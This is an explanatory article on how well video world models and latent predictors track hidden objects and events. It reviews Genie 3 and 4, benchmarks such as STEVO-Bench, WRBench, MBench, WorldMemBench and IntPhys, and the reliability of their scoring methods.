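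Google has given figures for Genie 3 that appear to conflict. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that its worlds remain "largely consistent for several minutes", but also that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute. Project Genie, the public prototype, launched in January 2026 with a limit of 60 seconds. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) list this limit among the model's known weaknesses in *Project Genie*. Later that year, Google said at the Game Developers Conference (GDC) that Genie 3's worlds begin to lose consistency after about a minute because of limited memory, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*.

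Most of the conflict disappears if one minute is how far back the model can retrieve information and several minutes is how long a world can stay coherent while the user keeps moving. On a three-minute walk down a street, each new house only has to fit with the houses of the last minute, so the street can look coherent the whole way. But if the user painted a wall at the start and then returns to it, the paint is outside the model's memory, and the wall may well be bare. Google's statement to game developers still sounds more pessimistic than the original announcement, perhaps because the company had in mind players who double back, as players of most games do.

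A minute is long for this field. At 24 frames per second, it is 1,440 frames, while NVIDIA's autoregressive models have a 34-frame window. It is unclear how Genie 3 stores that minute. If it stores something close to the frames themselves, copying could explain every successful return within the minute.

Project Genie's 60-second limit also makes it poorly suited to testing what happens when an object drops out of the model's memory. Everything the user has seen is at most a minute old, so all of it could still be in that memory. Such a test would require a version that allows longer sessions.

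### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express reported that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The doubling makes sense if Genie 3's limit was its one minute of memory or the 60-second cap on Project Genie, but two minutes would be no improvement on the "several minutes" that Google claimed for Genie 3 in 2025. Two minutes is also a maximum, and Genie 2's typical performance fell far short of its stated maximum.

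Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* warns that "visual details and object permanence can shift or drift over time", especially when a simulation runs for longer, after several complex changes by text prompt, or when the user moves around a scene. This presumably means that objects sometimes disappear, change or turn up somewhere else. Moving around is the most important condition here, because it is how objects go out of view and come back. DeepMind gives no failure rate. The Genie 3 announcement did not mention hidden objects in its list of limitations, but that doesn't mean Genie 4 is worse, since DeepMind may simply have become more candid.

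Genie 4's demonstrations are also harder to interpret, because text can supply more of the information about a scene. One published prompt specifies "exactly two axolotls", one near the camera and one further away among water plants. If the second axolotl swam behind a plant and came out again, the model might have kept track of it, or it might have added an axolotl because the prompt specifies two.

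DeepMind says that Google's Gemini models, which include language models, now also help to maintain a simulation's "coherence and continuity". The Indian Express describes the language model as a director that plans steps and checks frames. In an experiment with simulated robots, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. A caption stating that the coin is in the robot's left hand could bring the coin back even if the video model had kept no information about it. To find out how much of Genie 4's persistence comes from video prediction, researchers would have to repeat the same scenes without Gemini.

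## Tests that hide an event and then look again

Most of the developers' clips show things that should look the same when they come back into view, such as paint on a wall. In 2026, several research groups tested whether models also continue processes that should go on out of view, such as a fuse burning down behind a curtain. Most found that hidden processes tend to stop, but they disagree about how often, partly because of how they scored the results.

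### One task and five checks

In March 2026, Ziqi Ma, Mengzhan Liufu and Georgia Gkioxari of the California Institute of Technology introduced a test called STEVO-Bench in the paper *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*. Its 225 tasks fall into six categories: continuous processes, simple motion, changes in how objects relate to each other, causal changes, transformations of materials, and the expected behaviour of people and animals. For example, butter melts on a stove, a wine glass falls off a table, or a silkworm eats a leaf.

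The model receives a starting image and a written prompt. For ordinary video generators, the prompt describes a curtain or a piece of cardboard blocking the view, or the lights going off, and the view later returning. Interactive video models instead receive camera commands, such as 30 steps to the right and then 30 steps to the left.

In one task, a fuse is burning at one end when a heavy curtain drops in front of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can process video, answers a yes-or-no question for each of five checks:

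1. *Hiding.* The curtain must cover the fuse completely, and for some time, while it burns. The video fails if the fuse burns out before the curtain drops.
2. *Action.* The fuse must visibly catch light and begin to burn down.
3. *Progress.* When the curtain rises, the fuse must be shorter than it was when the curtain dropped.
4. *Physics.* Nothing impossible may happen, such as the burnt part growing back. A fuse that simply stops burning passes this check, because the progress check already covers that failure.
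5. *Coherence.* The same fuse must be in the same place, in the same room.

The hiding and action checks are control checks that show whether the test took place. The other three assess its outcome. A video counts as a success only if it passes all five.

### The same process with and without a curtain

The table gives the main results in per cent. The first five models are ordinary video generators and the last four take camera commands.

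| Model | View hidden | Progress | Physics | Coherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 55.4 | 0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0 |
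| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0 |
| GEN3C | 90.6 | 0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0 |

Even Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro succeeded less than one time in ten, and the interactive models never did. HY-WorldPlay has the most coherent videos in the table but no progress, roughly the score expected of a model that always put the old scene back. The interactive models may have made far fewer videos, so their zeros don't rule out occasional success. LingBot-World's percentages are consistent with as few as 59 videos, and a model that succeeds 3% of the time would score zero on that many about one time in six.

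The outcome percentages must be shares of nearly all the videos, including those in which no curtain dropped. According to the paper, the researchers exclude videos that fail a control check, which should leave only those in which the hiding worked. CogVideoX 1.5 hid the scene in 22.2% of its tasks, or 50 out of 225. If it made one video per task and only those 50 counted, a single success would be 2%, but the reported rate is 0.5%. Some of the weaker models' failures are therefore failures to follow the prompt.

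The researchers also had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate videos of processes with nothing blocking the view. The process moved on in 84.6% of cases in full view and in 17.4% when hidden, and success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The paper presents these figures as averages over the two models, but averaging the figures in its main table gives about 15.3% for hidden progress and 8.4% for success. The models' success rates in that table are 8.7% and 8.1%, and no weighting of these can produce 12.4%, so the comparison must use a different set of videos. It may include only videos that passed both control checks, which would put the average success rate between 11% and 14%. However, 17.4% is also exactly Veo 3's figure for hidden progress in the main table, so there may just be a mistake. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the two sets of numbers are best kept apart. But a different denominator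 is unlikely to remove a drop as large as the one from 84.6% to 17.4%.

This drop is the most informative result in the study because it shows that the models can usually generate the process. In one Veo 3 example, an air mattress with an open valve goes flat if the lights stay on but stops deflating if they go off. A model that makes the frames before and after a gap match each other, as whole-clip generators can, might well fail like this, because the matching that makes a coin reappear correctly would also keep a leaking mattress full.

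Interactive models also tended not to follow the camera commands on the rare occasions when they continued a process. In one example, the user keeps telling the camera to turn right while a rocket takes off, but the camera tilts up to follow the rocket. The launch stays in view, so the video can't show whether the model would have continued it unseen.

### Whether the object ever left the view

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of this problem, WRBench, with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In a typical scene, a cat on a bedroom floor jumps onto the bed while the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should then be on the bed, but the video might instead show it on the floor, show two cats or show none. The camera might also never turn away, in which case a cat on the bed is no evidence that the model kept track of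 an unseen event.

To separate these outcomes, Lu and colleagues score six things:

- how precisely the camera followed a specified path
- for models that accept only text, whether the camera turned the way the prompt asked
- whether the picture stayed intact
- whether the event looked right while it was in view
- whether the object went out of view and came back clearly enough to judge
- whether it came back in the right place and in the right state

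The last score covers only videos in which the object clearly left and returned. Of the 9,600 videos, 2,073 (about 22%) qualified.

The share of clips in which the object leaves view and returns varies widely between models. GEN3C, which builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from an existing video, brought the object back in 73% of its clips. Kling v2.6, which accepts only text and an image, did so in 3.3%, mostly because it kept the object on screen. Videos that keep the object on screen can look excellent, but they provide almost no evidence about how a model handles hidden objects. WanX2.1 I2V Turbo had the highest score for the state of a returning object, 0.777, but the object returned in only 1% of its clips.

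The three models that brought the object back in more than half their clips had state scores of 0.616, 0.640 and 0.664. To produce these scores, Qwen-3.5-9B, a language model that can process images, answers a fixed set of questions about each video, and the probabilities it gives to the correct answers are averaged. A score of 0.64 could mean that it gave the correct answers moderate probabilities for every video, or high probabilities for some videos and low ones for others. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models and events than for estimating how often a model gets the hidden state right.

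One such comparison suggests that the filter does not distort the state scores much. Objects returned clearly in 13% of clips when the camera turned in one direction and in 40% when it turned in the other, but the average state score differed by less than 0.01. The quality of the visible picture was a better predictor, but only a moderate one. Across the 23 models, the correlations between scores for objects in view and scores for returning objects ranged from 0.60 to 0.79.

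The prompts in WRBench state the event, in this case that the cat jumps onto the bed. Showing the cat there afterward is therefore weaker evidence of tracking, since the model might just be following the prompt. The failures are more striking because the model got the cat's final position wrong even with that help.

### Moving an object and changing it in place

In WRBench, an object can move to a new place, change in another way (such as by folding or tipping over), do both, or do neither. Each of the 25 groups of scenes includes all four versions, so researchers can isolate the effect of each kind of event.

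Models scored much higher when the hidden object moved than when it changed in place. Adding a move raised the state score of the returning object by 0.038 on average, while adding a change in place lowered it by 0.068. GEN3C scored 0.711 on events in which the object moved and 0.559 on those in which it changed in place. The scores were 0.720 and 0.591 for InSpatio World, which transforms an existing video, and 0.682 and 0.611 for a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. The gap was widest for GEN3C, which keeps the most detailed record of the scene's geometry. This makes sense, because a stored record of a cloth lying flat doesn't help a model draw the cloth after someone has folded it while it was out of view.

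Lu and colleagues suggest that a move gives the model a new location as a target, with the rest of the scene as a guide, while a change in place does not. But some of the difficulty arises before anything goes out of view. Adding a change in place lowered the score for an object's visible position by 0.114, more than it lowered any score after the object came back into view, but the score for its visible state fell by only 0.031, which was not statistically significant. So the models seem to have drawn the folded cloth about as well as other events while it was in view, and lost some of the change when the camera turned away.

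The models could often predict the hidden object's new position by continuing its last visible motion, so their better scores for moves don't show that they kept track of it.

Making the model bigger did not help. In a version of Wan 2.1 adapted for camera control, the state score for returning objects fell from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion. The larger model brought the object back more often (18.2% of clips against 13.8%), so the two scores come from different sets of clips. Each set probably has fewer than 100 clips, and the scores are poor evidence that size does harm. A comparison of two sizes of Wan 2.2 found a smaller drop, from 0.664 to 0.649. Neither comparison shows the improvement that OpenAI's remarks about scale would suggest. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with the Rubik's Cube, the larger model also did worse at first and overtook the smaller one only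 after more training.

### Scenes that come back unchanged

Some tests are less demanding because nothing in the room is supposed to change, so the model only has to reproduce the room as it was. *MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests interactive models this way. The camera moves until a chosen object is out of view, stays still for a fixed time, and then returns along the same path. The videos last 25 seconds. Image-analysis software compares the scene before and after, for instance by estimating whether points on the furniture still line up.

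A model could do well on such a test by hardly moving the camera. To prevent this, MBench combines *C*, the share of cases in which the object really did leave and return, with *S*, the average consistency in those cases:

*M* = 2*SC* / (*S* + *C*)

A model with a consistency of 0.9 that lets the object leave in only a fifth of cases would score 0.33. The published scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, and they show that most of the interactive models have difficulty even with an unchanging scene. On the alignment of points in the scene, HY-WorldPlay scored 68, LingBot-World 8 and Matrix-Game 2.0 3. On whether a person came back with the same face, HY-WorldPlay again led the interactive models, with 52.

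*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) covers several models released since the summer, including LingBot-World-v2, Matrix-Game 3.5, Evoke and DreamX-World. It also has the camera look away more than once. Averaged over nine models, every measure of consistency fell with each return. The similarity of objects to their first appearance dropped by 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the first return and the third. This is partly because the camera drifts, so by the third return it points at a slightly different part of the room. But consistency also fell when the camera had clearly left and come back to the right view. All nine models build each new segment of video on their own earlier output, so an error in the colour of a wardrobe can carry over to the next.

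An experiment with LingBot-World-v2 gives some evidence on whether the models keep a record of the scene or go back to old frames. Zhou and colleagues ran the same model with its full history available and again with only the recent part. Without the older history, the score for a person's face on return fell from 0.534 to 0.392, and the score for clothing and general appearance fell from 0.645 to 0.540. The score for whether hidden events had moved on stayed at 0.667. The model evidently relies on its older history to restore how people look, as it would if it were copying from old frames. It seems to rely on that history much less to advance hidden events.

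### Why so many scenes freeze

The models that preserve a scene best are often the worst at showing it change. In MBench, HY-WorldPlay scored 50 for whether hidden processes progressed, while LingBot-World scored 96 and Yume-1.5 98. WorldMemBench has 60 cases in which an event should begin before the camera turns away. Its overall event score is the share of events that start, multiplied by the average score of those events.

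| Model | Same face on return | Events started (of 60) | Score once started | Overall event score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.828 | 19 | 0.928 | 0.294 |
| Evoke | 0.550 | 49 | 0.865 | 0.706 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 0.534 | 53 | 0.788 | 0.696 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.483 | 3 | 0.917 | 0.046 |
| LingBot-World | 0.393 | 56 | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| YUME | 0.298 | 54 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| DreamX-World | 0.286 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.563 |
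| SANA-WM | 0.134 | 35 | 0.711 | 0.415 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.019 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.240 |

Newer versions still show this trade-off. LingBot-World-v2 is better than its predecessor at faces and worse at events, and the reverse is true of Matrix-Game 3.5. Evoke is the best evidence that a model can do both reasonably well, ranking second for faces and third for events.

The table also shows that a scene can look "frozen" because the event never started, rather than because the model lost track of it. HY-WorldPlay's overall event score is low because it started only 19 of the 60 events, so much of its failure occurs before the camera moves. It had the highest score of all on events that had started, but those 19 may have been the easiest cases, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating scores for started events as a measure of memory alone.

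Training footage is a likely cause of the freezing. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* notes that developers want footage with many camera movements and often get it by rendering static virtual scenes. HY-WorldPlay trained partly on renderings of reconstructed three-dimensional scenes, and LingBot-World on renderings from a game engine. In such footage, whenever the camera turns away and back, everything is exactly where it was, so a model that learns to freeze the scene is predicting its training data correctly. If this explanation is right, the models might do better after training on footage in which things change while the camera is elsewhere, and their test results would reflect developers' data more than the limits of video prediction. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not retrain a model to check it. It also can't fully explain the results for ordinary video generators,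 which train on footage with much more movement and still let hidden processes stall.

Adding a memory module may make the freezing worse. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* reports that VMem, which stores and retrieves earlier views of a scene, reproduced the first frame almost perfectly but failed to continue the process. The researchers conclude that memory modules strengthen the bias towards static scenes. They base this broad conclusion on one model, which they judged by eye because its videos broke down whenever the camera turned. They also did not compare VMem with a version without memory. The WRBench results are consistent with their conclusion, since GEN3C, which stores geometry, had the widest gap between moves and changes in place, but the models in WRBench differ in many other ways.

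### One model, three verdicts

LingBot-World scored 96 out of 100 for hidden processes in MBench and had the best overall event score in WorldMemBench. But in STEVO-Bench, processes progressed in only 3.4% of its videos. If all three tests measure the same ability, at least one must be very inaccurate.

The camera probably explains some of the difference. In WRBench, LingBot-World followed the requested camera path less accurately than any other model that accepts one, and only about 6% of its clips showed the object returning after a clear absence. If the camera stays on the fuse, the fuse can burn down in full view. WorldMemBench is vulnerable to this because its event score requires the event to start but not the object to leave the picture, and its judge receives the planned camera movements, not the actual ones. Several people worked on both WorldMemBench and LingBot-World, which doesn't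 prove bias but is a reason to want independent replication.

This can't fully explain the score in MBench, which does check whether the object left. The remaining difference may come from the scoring, as MBench's judge rates progress from 1 to 5, while STEVO-Bench requires a yes from each of three runs of its judge. Nobody has tested this by running the three scoring methods on the same videos.

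### How far to trust the automatic judges

All four benchmarks use AI models to judge events, because people can't easily watch thousands of videos. STEVO-Bench compared its judge with three human annotators on 180 videos. The judge agreed with a human 79.5% of the time on whether a process had progressed, while the humans agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge is as reliable as a person.

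People aren't very reliable at judging whether a video shows progress. Since most of the videos show none, two raters who nearly always answer no will agree most of the time. A fairer measure gives equal weight to the yes cases and the no cases, so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. By this measure, the judge scored 0.644 and the humans 0.623. Much of the disagreement seems to come from borderline cases, such as how far a mattress has to sink before it counts as deflated.

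Requiring all three runs to answer yes before counting progress makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. If a single run recognises real progress 90% of the time, and the runs make independent errors, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time. The true rate of hidden progress may therefore be somewhat higher than 17.4%. It is unlikely to be several times higher, since the judge found progress in 84.6% of the videos where nothing blocked the view.

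The other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Lu and colleagues collected 2,547 human verdicts, mostly on which of two videos was better in a specific respect. For the state of a returning object, their automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human choices and clearly contradicted them in only 8 of 136 pairs, so they rank videos fairly well. In MBench, the correlation for hidden progress was 0.83 among eight text-driven models but 0.54 among the six interactive ones, which include LingBot-World. With so few models, neither figure is precise. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 over 50 videos for their overall event score, and 0.40 for the part about causes and physics.

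Errors of this size could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores, such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro. They are much less likely to explain the gap between visible and hidden processes, or why HY-WorldPlay showed the same tendency to freeze in tests with different judges.

### State that the serving software discards

Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that the software running the models causes a problem that MBench and WRBench attribute to the models themselves. This software sets aside working memory for each user request and clears much of it when the request ends. For a chatbot this is harmless, because the software can rebuild the memory by processing the conversation again. A generated world also depends on random numbers, which the software can't recover from the user's inputs. If it discards them, along with any stored frames, the next request continues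 a slightly different world.

To test this, Lin generated part of a video, saved the software's state at that point, and then steered the model elsewhere. Lin then restored the saved state and let the model continue. The result matched, bit for bit, a run that had never gone elsewhere. This worked for three models with very different designs. For Cosmos3-Nano, a small version of Cosmos 3, the saved state was one frame and the state of the random number generator. For WorldMem, it was a bank of stored frames, and for Matrix-Game 2.0, about 1.67 gigabytes of the transformer's working memory. Replacing only the random numbers changed the outcome, so the models were using what Lin had restored.

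This result is useful for anyone who wants to build a game that players can leave and come back to, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of the benchmark results. Restoring a saved state returns the world to an earlier moment. If the fuse was half burnt when the software saved it, it will still be half burnt when the user returns, however long they were away. Lin accepts this, and claims only that software can return a world unchanged, not that it can simulate hidden events. The argument therefore doesn't weaken the central finding of STEVO-Bench and WRBench.

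That explanation might still apply to static scenes, but there too the evidence is against it as a general explanation. In WorldMemBench, four of the models, including both versions of LingBot-World, had access to their full history throughout each video, and their scenes still deteriorated with each return.

In Lin's experiment, Cosmos3-Nano generated each new segment from a single frame. That frame and the random number generator were enough to reproduce the following video exactly, so the model carried no record of hidden objects beyond that frame from one segment to the next.

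## Tests of surprise at impossible events

The tests in the previous section require the model to generate the event. If the curtain never drops or the camera never turns, researchers can't judge whether the model kept track of the hidden object. These tests also exclude latent predictors such as V-JEPA 2, which don't generate pictures. In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers supply the whole clip and measure how far the model's predictions are from what happens next. The predictions can take any form, so latent predictors can be tested too.

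### From looking times to prediction error

With infants, researchers infer surprise from looking time. With models, they usually use prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, set out a method that several later papers adopt or adapt. They slide a short window along the clip, often 16 frames long. At each position, the model receives the first few frames of the window, called the context, and predicts the rest. For V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, the surprise at position *t* is

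*S*(*t*) = ‖*P*(*E*(context)) − *Ē*(window)‖₁

where the difference covers only the frames after the context. As before, *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *Ē* the second copy of the encoder. The average of *S*(*t*) over all positions gives one number for the clip. A model's score is the percentage of matched pairs in which the impossible clip gets the higher number, so guessing scores 50%. Some models allow a different measure. *PhiZero* (2026), for example, picks the clip to which its model gives the higher probability as the possible one.

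Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and then the screen drops. The ball is there in the possible clip and missing in the impossible one. The clips are identical until the screen drops, so any difference in surprise must come from the model's predictions about later frames. A model that predicts a ball will have a larger prediction error when the ball is missing.

But a model with no memory could also get this pair right if its error happened to be higher for bare tables than for balls. To prevent this, the benchmark IntPhys adds two more clips in which no ball goes behind the screen, so the bare table is now possible and the ball is impossible. Suppose a memoryless model has an error of 0.6 for every bare table and 0.5 for every ball. It gets the original pair right and the new pair wrong, for a score of 50%. A model can get both pairs right only if its error depends on whether a ball went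 behind the screen.

### Models that start with objects

Two well-known early models, ADEPT (Kevin Smith and colleagues, 2019) and PLATO (Luis Piloto and colleagues, 2022), had help representing objects. According to Xie and Alanwar, ADEPT's designers built it to maintain probabilities for the state of each object during occlusion, while PLATO learned its responses from input already organised around objects. The success of such models shows that a system can detect impossible events when its design or input already separates objects, but not that predicting ordinary video would lead a model to represent objects.

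### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, which has no built-in representation of objects, on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. IntPhys consists of pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes. GRASP is also simulated but covers more kinds of physics, and InfLevel uses video of real objects. For comparison, they also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the language models don't predict video, they were shown both clips in a pair and asked which one was impossible.

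The largest V-JEPA model scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The other types of model did only slightly better than networks with random weights. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differ in training data and other details, so the comparison doesn't prove that predicting features caused the difference in scores. Garrido and colleagues say that pixel predictors and language models might still acquire this understanding.

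The table shows the average scores, in per cent, of a smaller V-JEPA model trained five times on instructional videos and of 20 untrained networks. It includes every property on which training made a statistically significant difference.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity of motion | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
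| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity of motion | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Object permanence is the only property on which V-JEPA beat untrained networks in all three benchmarks. It did not reliably beat them on colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. It fell short on those two InfLevel properties partly because the tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't use that clip. The untrained networks' GRASP scores differ from the 50% expected of a network that has learned nothing, so some GRASP videos must contain irrelevant clues.

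V-JEPA scored over 70% on every IntPhys property even when trained on 128 hours of instructional video instead of about 15 years of it. The researchers kept the total amount of training the same, so the model went through the smaller collection many times. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount, as a model trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance. Larger models tended to do better, but one with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.

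Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require built-in knowledge of objects. If the scores measure understanding, this conclusion holds for machines, but the scores don't show how infants acquire that understanding.

The most relevant results for hidden objects come from IntPhys's private test set, which separates violations in full view from violations behind a screen. For object permanence, the largest V-JEPA model chose wrongly in 0.56% of pairs with a hidden violation, while people were wrong in 15%. A model without memory would be wrong about half the time, so V-JEPA's prediction error in these short scenes evidently depends on what happened before the object disappeared.

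The models did much worse when clips were scored one at a time, without a matching clip for comparison. This test measures how often an impossible clip has higher surprise than a possible clip from any scene. When each clip was scored by its highest surprise instead of its average, the largest model had an error rate of 28.1% for hidden violations and 8% for visible ones, compared with 30% and 18% for people. A smaller V-JEPA model had an error rate of 47.8% for hidden violations, hardly better than guessing, although it was wrong on only 1.8% of matched pairs.

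### IntPhys 2

Several members of the same team at Meta then built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made with the Unreal game engine. The scenes have realistic lighting and backgrounds, and the objects stay out of view for longer than in earlier benchmarks. Sometimes a cup or a sheet of fabric hides them, and sometimes the camera moves behind a wall and comes back. Each scene again has two possible and two impossible clips. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

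| | Main set | Held-out set | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | 100 | 99.3 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 87.2 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 49.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 41.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
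| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 | – |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 53.8%, and Cosmos's fell from 85.4% to chance. Human accuracy stayed above 90%, even though people rated each clip separately, which is harder than comparing a pair.

Even the models' small margins above 50% are probably inflated. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and, except on the held-out set, reported the best run in each column. V-JEPA's 63.5% for permanence with a fixed camera corresponds to 33 correct pairs out of 52. Random guessing would score at least that high about 3.5% of the time, and the best of twelve independent attempts would do so about a third of the time. The 67.7% with a moving camera is less likely to be luck, since the best of twelve random attempts would score that high only about 3% of the time. But the paper reports 64 scores for combinations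 of model, property and camera, and one or two of them could easily be that high by chance. The clearest exception is V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity of motion with a moving camera, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

The models may have failed because their context was too short. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with windows of less than three seconds, and Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most of the tests impossible for these two models. To test a longer context, they plotted V-JEPA's surprise in one scene using widely spaced frames, so that the context reached back almost 200 frames. Surprise rose when a ball rolled into view and sped up. But when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the clips where it was missing. They also had Cosmos continue the same scene, and the ball never came back. In one version, the ball had already vanished from the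 tokenizer's compressed copy of the context while it was still visible in the original, so compression may partly explain the failure.

Later results on IntPhys 2 are not much better. Xie and Alanwar tested a version of V-JEPA 2 with six context lengths, and it scored between 52.8% and 54.0%. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) describes an easier test, in which researchers trained a probe to separate possible from impossible clips using the features of a larger V-JEPA 2 model. The probe was right about 58% of the time on new scenes. A similar probe was right about 98% of the time at identifying which of four appearances a scene had, so the features clearly contained plenty of visual information.

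### What a high score can mean

V-JEPA scores higher on pairs than on single clips because impossible events raise its surprise by less than surprise ordinarily varies between scenes. In the object-permanence pairs of the public IntPhys set, the impossible clip's average surprise was higher by only 0.0078, or 1.4%, on a base of about 0.56. A pairwise score counts how often the impossible clip has the higher surprise, regardless of the size of the difference. A model would therefore score 100% if it always predicted something very slightly more like a ball than like a bare table.

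The score also depends on how researchers calculate it. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best result for each property. For IntPhys, they instead took the lowest surprise across all context lengths at each starting frame, which filters out errors caused by ordinary events such as an object entering the picture. Xie and Alanwar got 84.2% for a version of V-JEPA 2 with a fixed context of two frames, but 70.0% with their own implementation of the lowest-surprise rule. That implementation doesn't reproduce the published results, so the lower score may reflect the implementation more than the rule. The effect is clearer for Cosmos, which scored about 85% on the original IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues compared its predictions with the real video in compressed form, but scored at chance when they decoded the predictions and compared pixels.

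*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires a model to rank the clips within a scene consistently, so a model can classify most clips correctly and still fail. Because the scoring rules differ, scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same videos.

A short context changes what the test measures. With a two-frame context, the model can predict the ball only if those frames contain some sign of it, which usually means the ball is still in view. The model then predicts the next 14 frames, just under two seconds of video at the rate used for IntPhys. This is closer to extending a visible ball's path past a screen than to remembering a ball that is already hidden. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did fairly well with a two-frame context throughout. They suggest that predicting far ahead may be easier for it than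 remembering, but they did not test this explanation.

Measured surprise could also come from the encoder that supplies the correct answer, *Ē*, because it processes the whole window, including the context. Its features for a bare table could therefore differ depending on whether a ball had just gone behind the screen. If a vanished ball gave the table unusual features, the error would rise even if the predictor had no information about the ball. This may partly explain why, as Xie and Alanwar found, a model's accuracy on IntPhys doesn't correspond to the information its predictor has about a hidden object.

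Surprise may also reflect movement or sudden changes in the picture. Xie and Alanwar measured V-JEPA 2's prediction error on three collections of filmed magic tricks that people had rated for surprise. The error followed the amount of motion, and matched the moments people found surprising no better than motion did. This is only weak evidence about hidden objects, because few of the rated moments in the collection they checked came just after a closed hand opened. Using matched clips also removes much of the problem, since most of the motion is the same in both. But a model could still detect a ball vanishing in full view by expecting each frame to resemble the one before, so violations behind a screen are a more useful test of object permanence.

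Even so, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles object permanence better. Xie and Alanwar gave V-JEPA 2's predictor extra training on simple animations in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame. Only the background persisted, yet the score on IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 88.7%. The training may have helped just by adapting the model to simulated scenes. Similar training with objects that stayed still raised the score more, to 93.8%, so persistence may have helped as well, but the two kinds of training produced about equal scores under the lowest-surprise rule.

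*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes checking more directly, by measuring whether the error is concentrated at the place and time of the violation. If the ball is missing from the left of the table, the error should rise there when the screen drops. A pairwise score would also count an increase in error in the clouds, or three seconds earlier, even though that increase would have nothing to do with the ball.

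### The same dispute over infants

Psychologists have had a similar argument about the 1985 drawbridge experiment, in which infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a hidden box than when it stopped at the box. Critics such as Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling attributed this to novelty and familiarity. The infants had already watched the full swing repeatedly, so novelty alone would have made them look longer at the shorter one. But infants who are not yet bored with something may prefer to keep watching it, and the test usually began once looking time had fallen by half, so some infants may still have been interested in the full swing.

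The defenders' best reply is the control experiment with the box to one side. If infants simply liked the familiar swing, they should have preferred it there too, but they did not. This reply is good but not conclusive, because moving the box also changes what the infants see. Garrido and colleagues are similarly measured, saying that showing infants one event repeatedly before the test reduces such explanations "to some degree".

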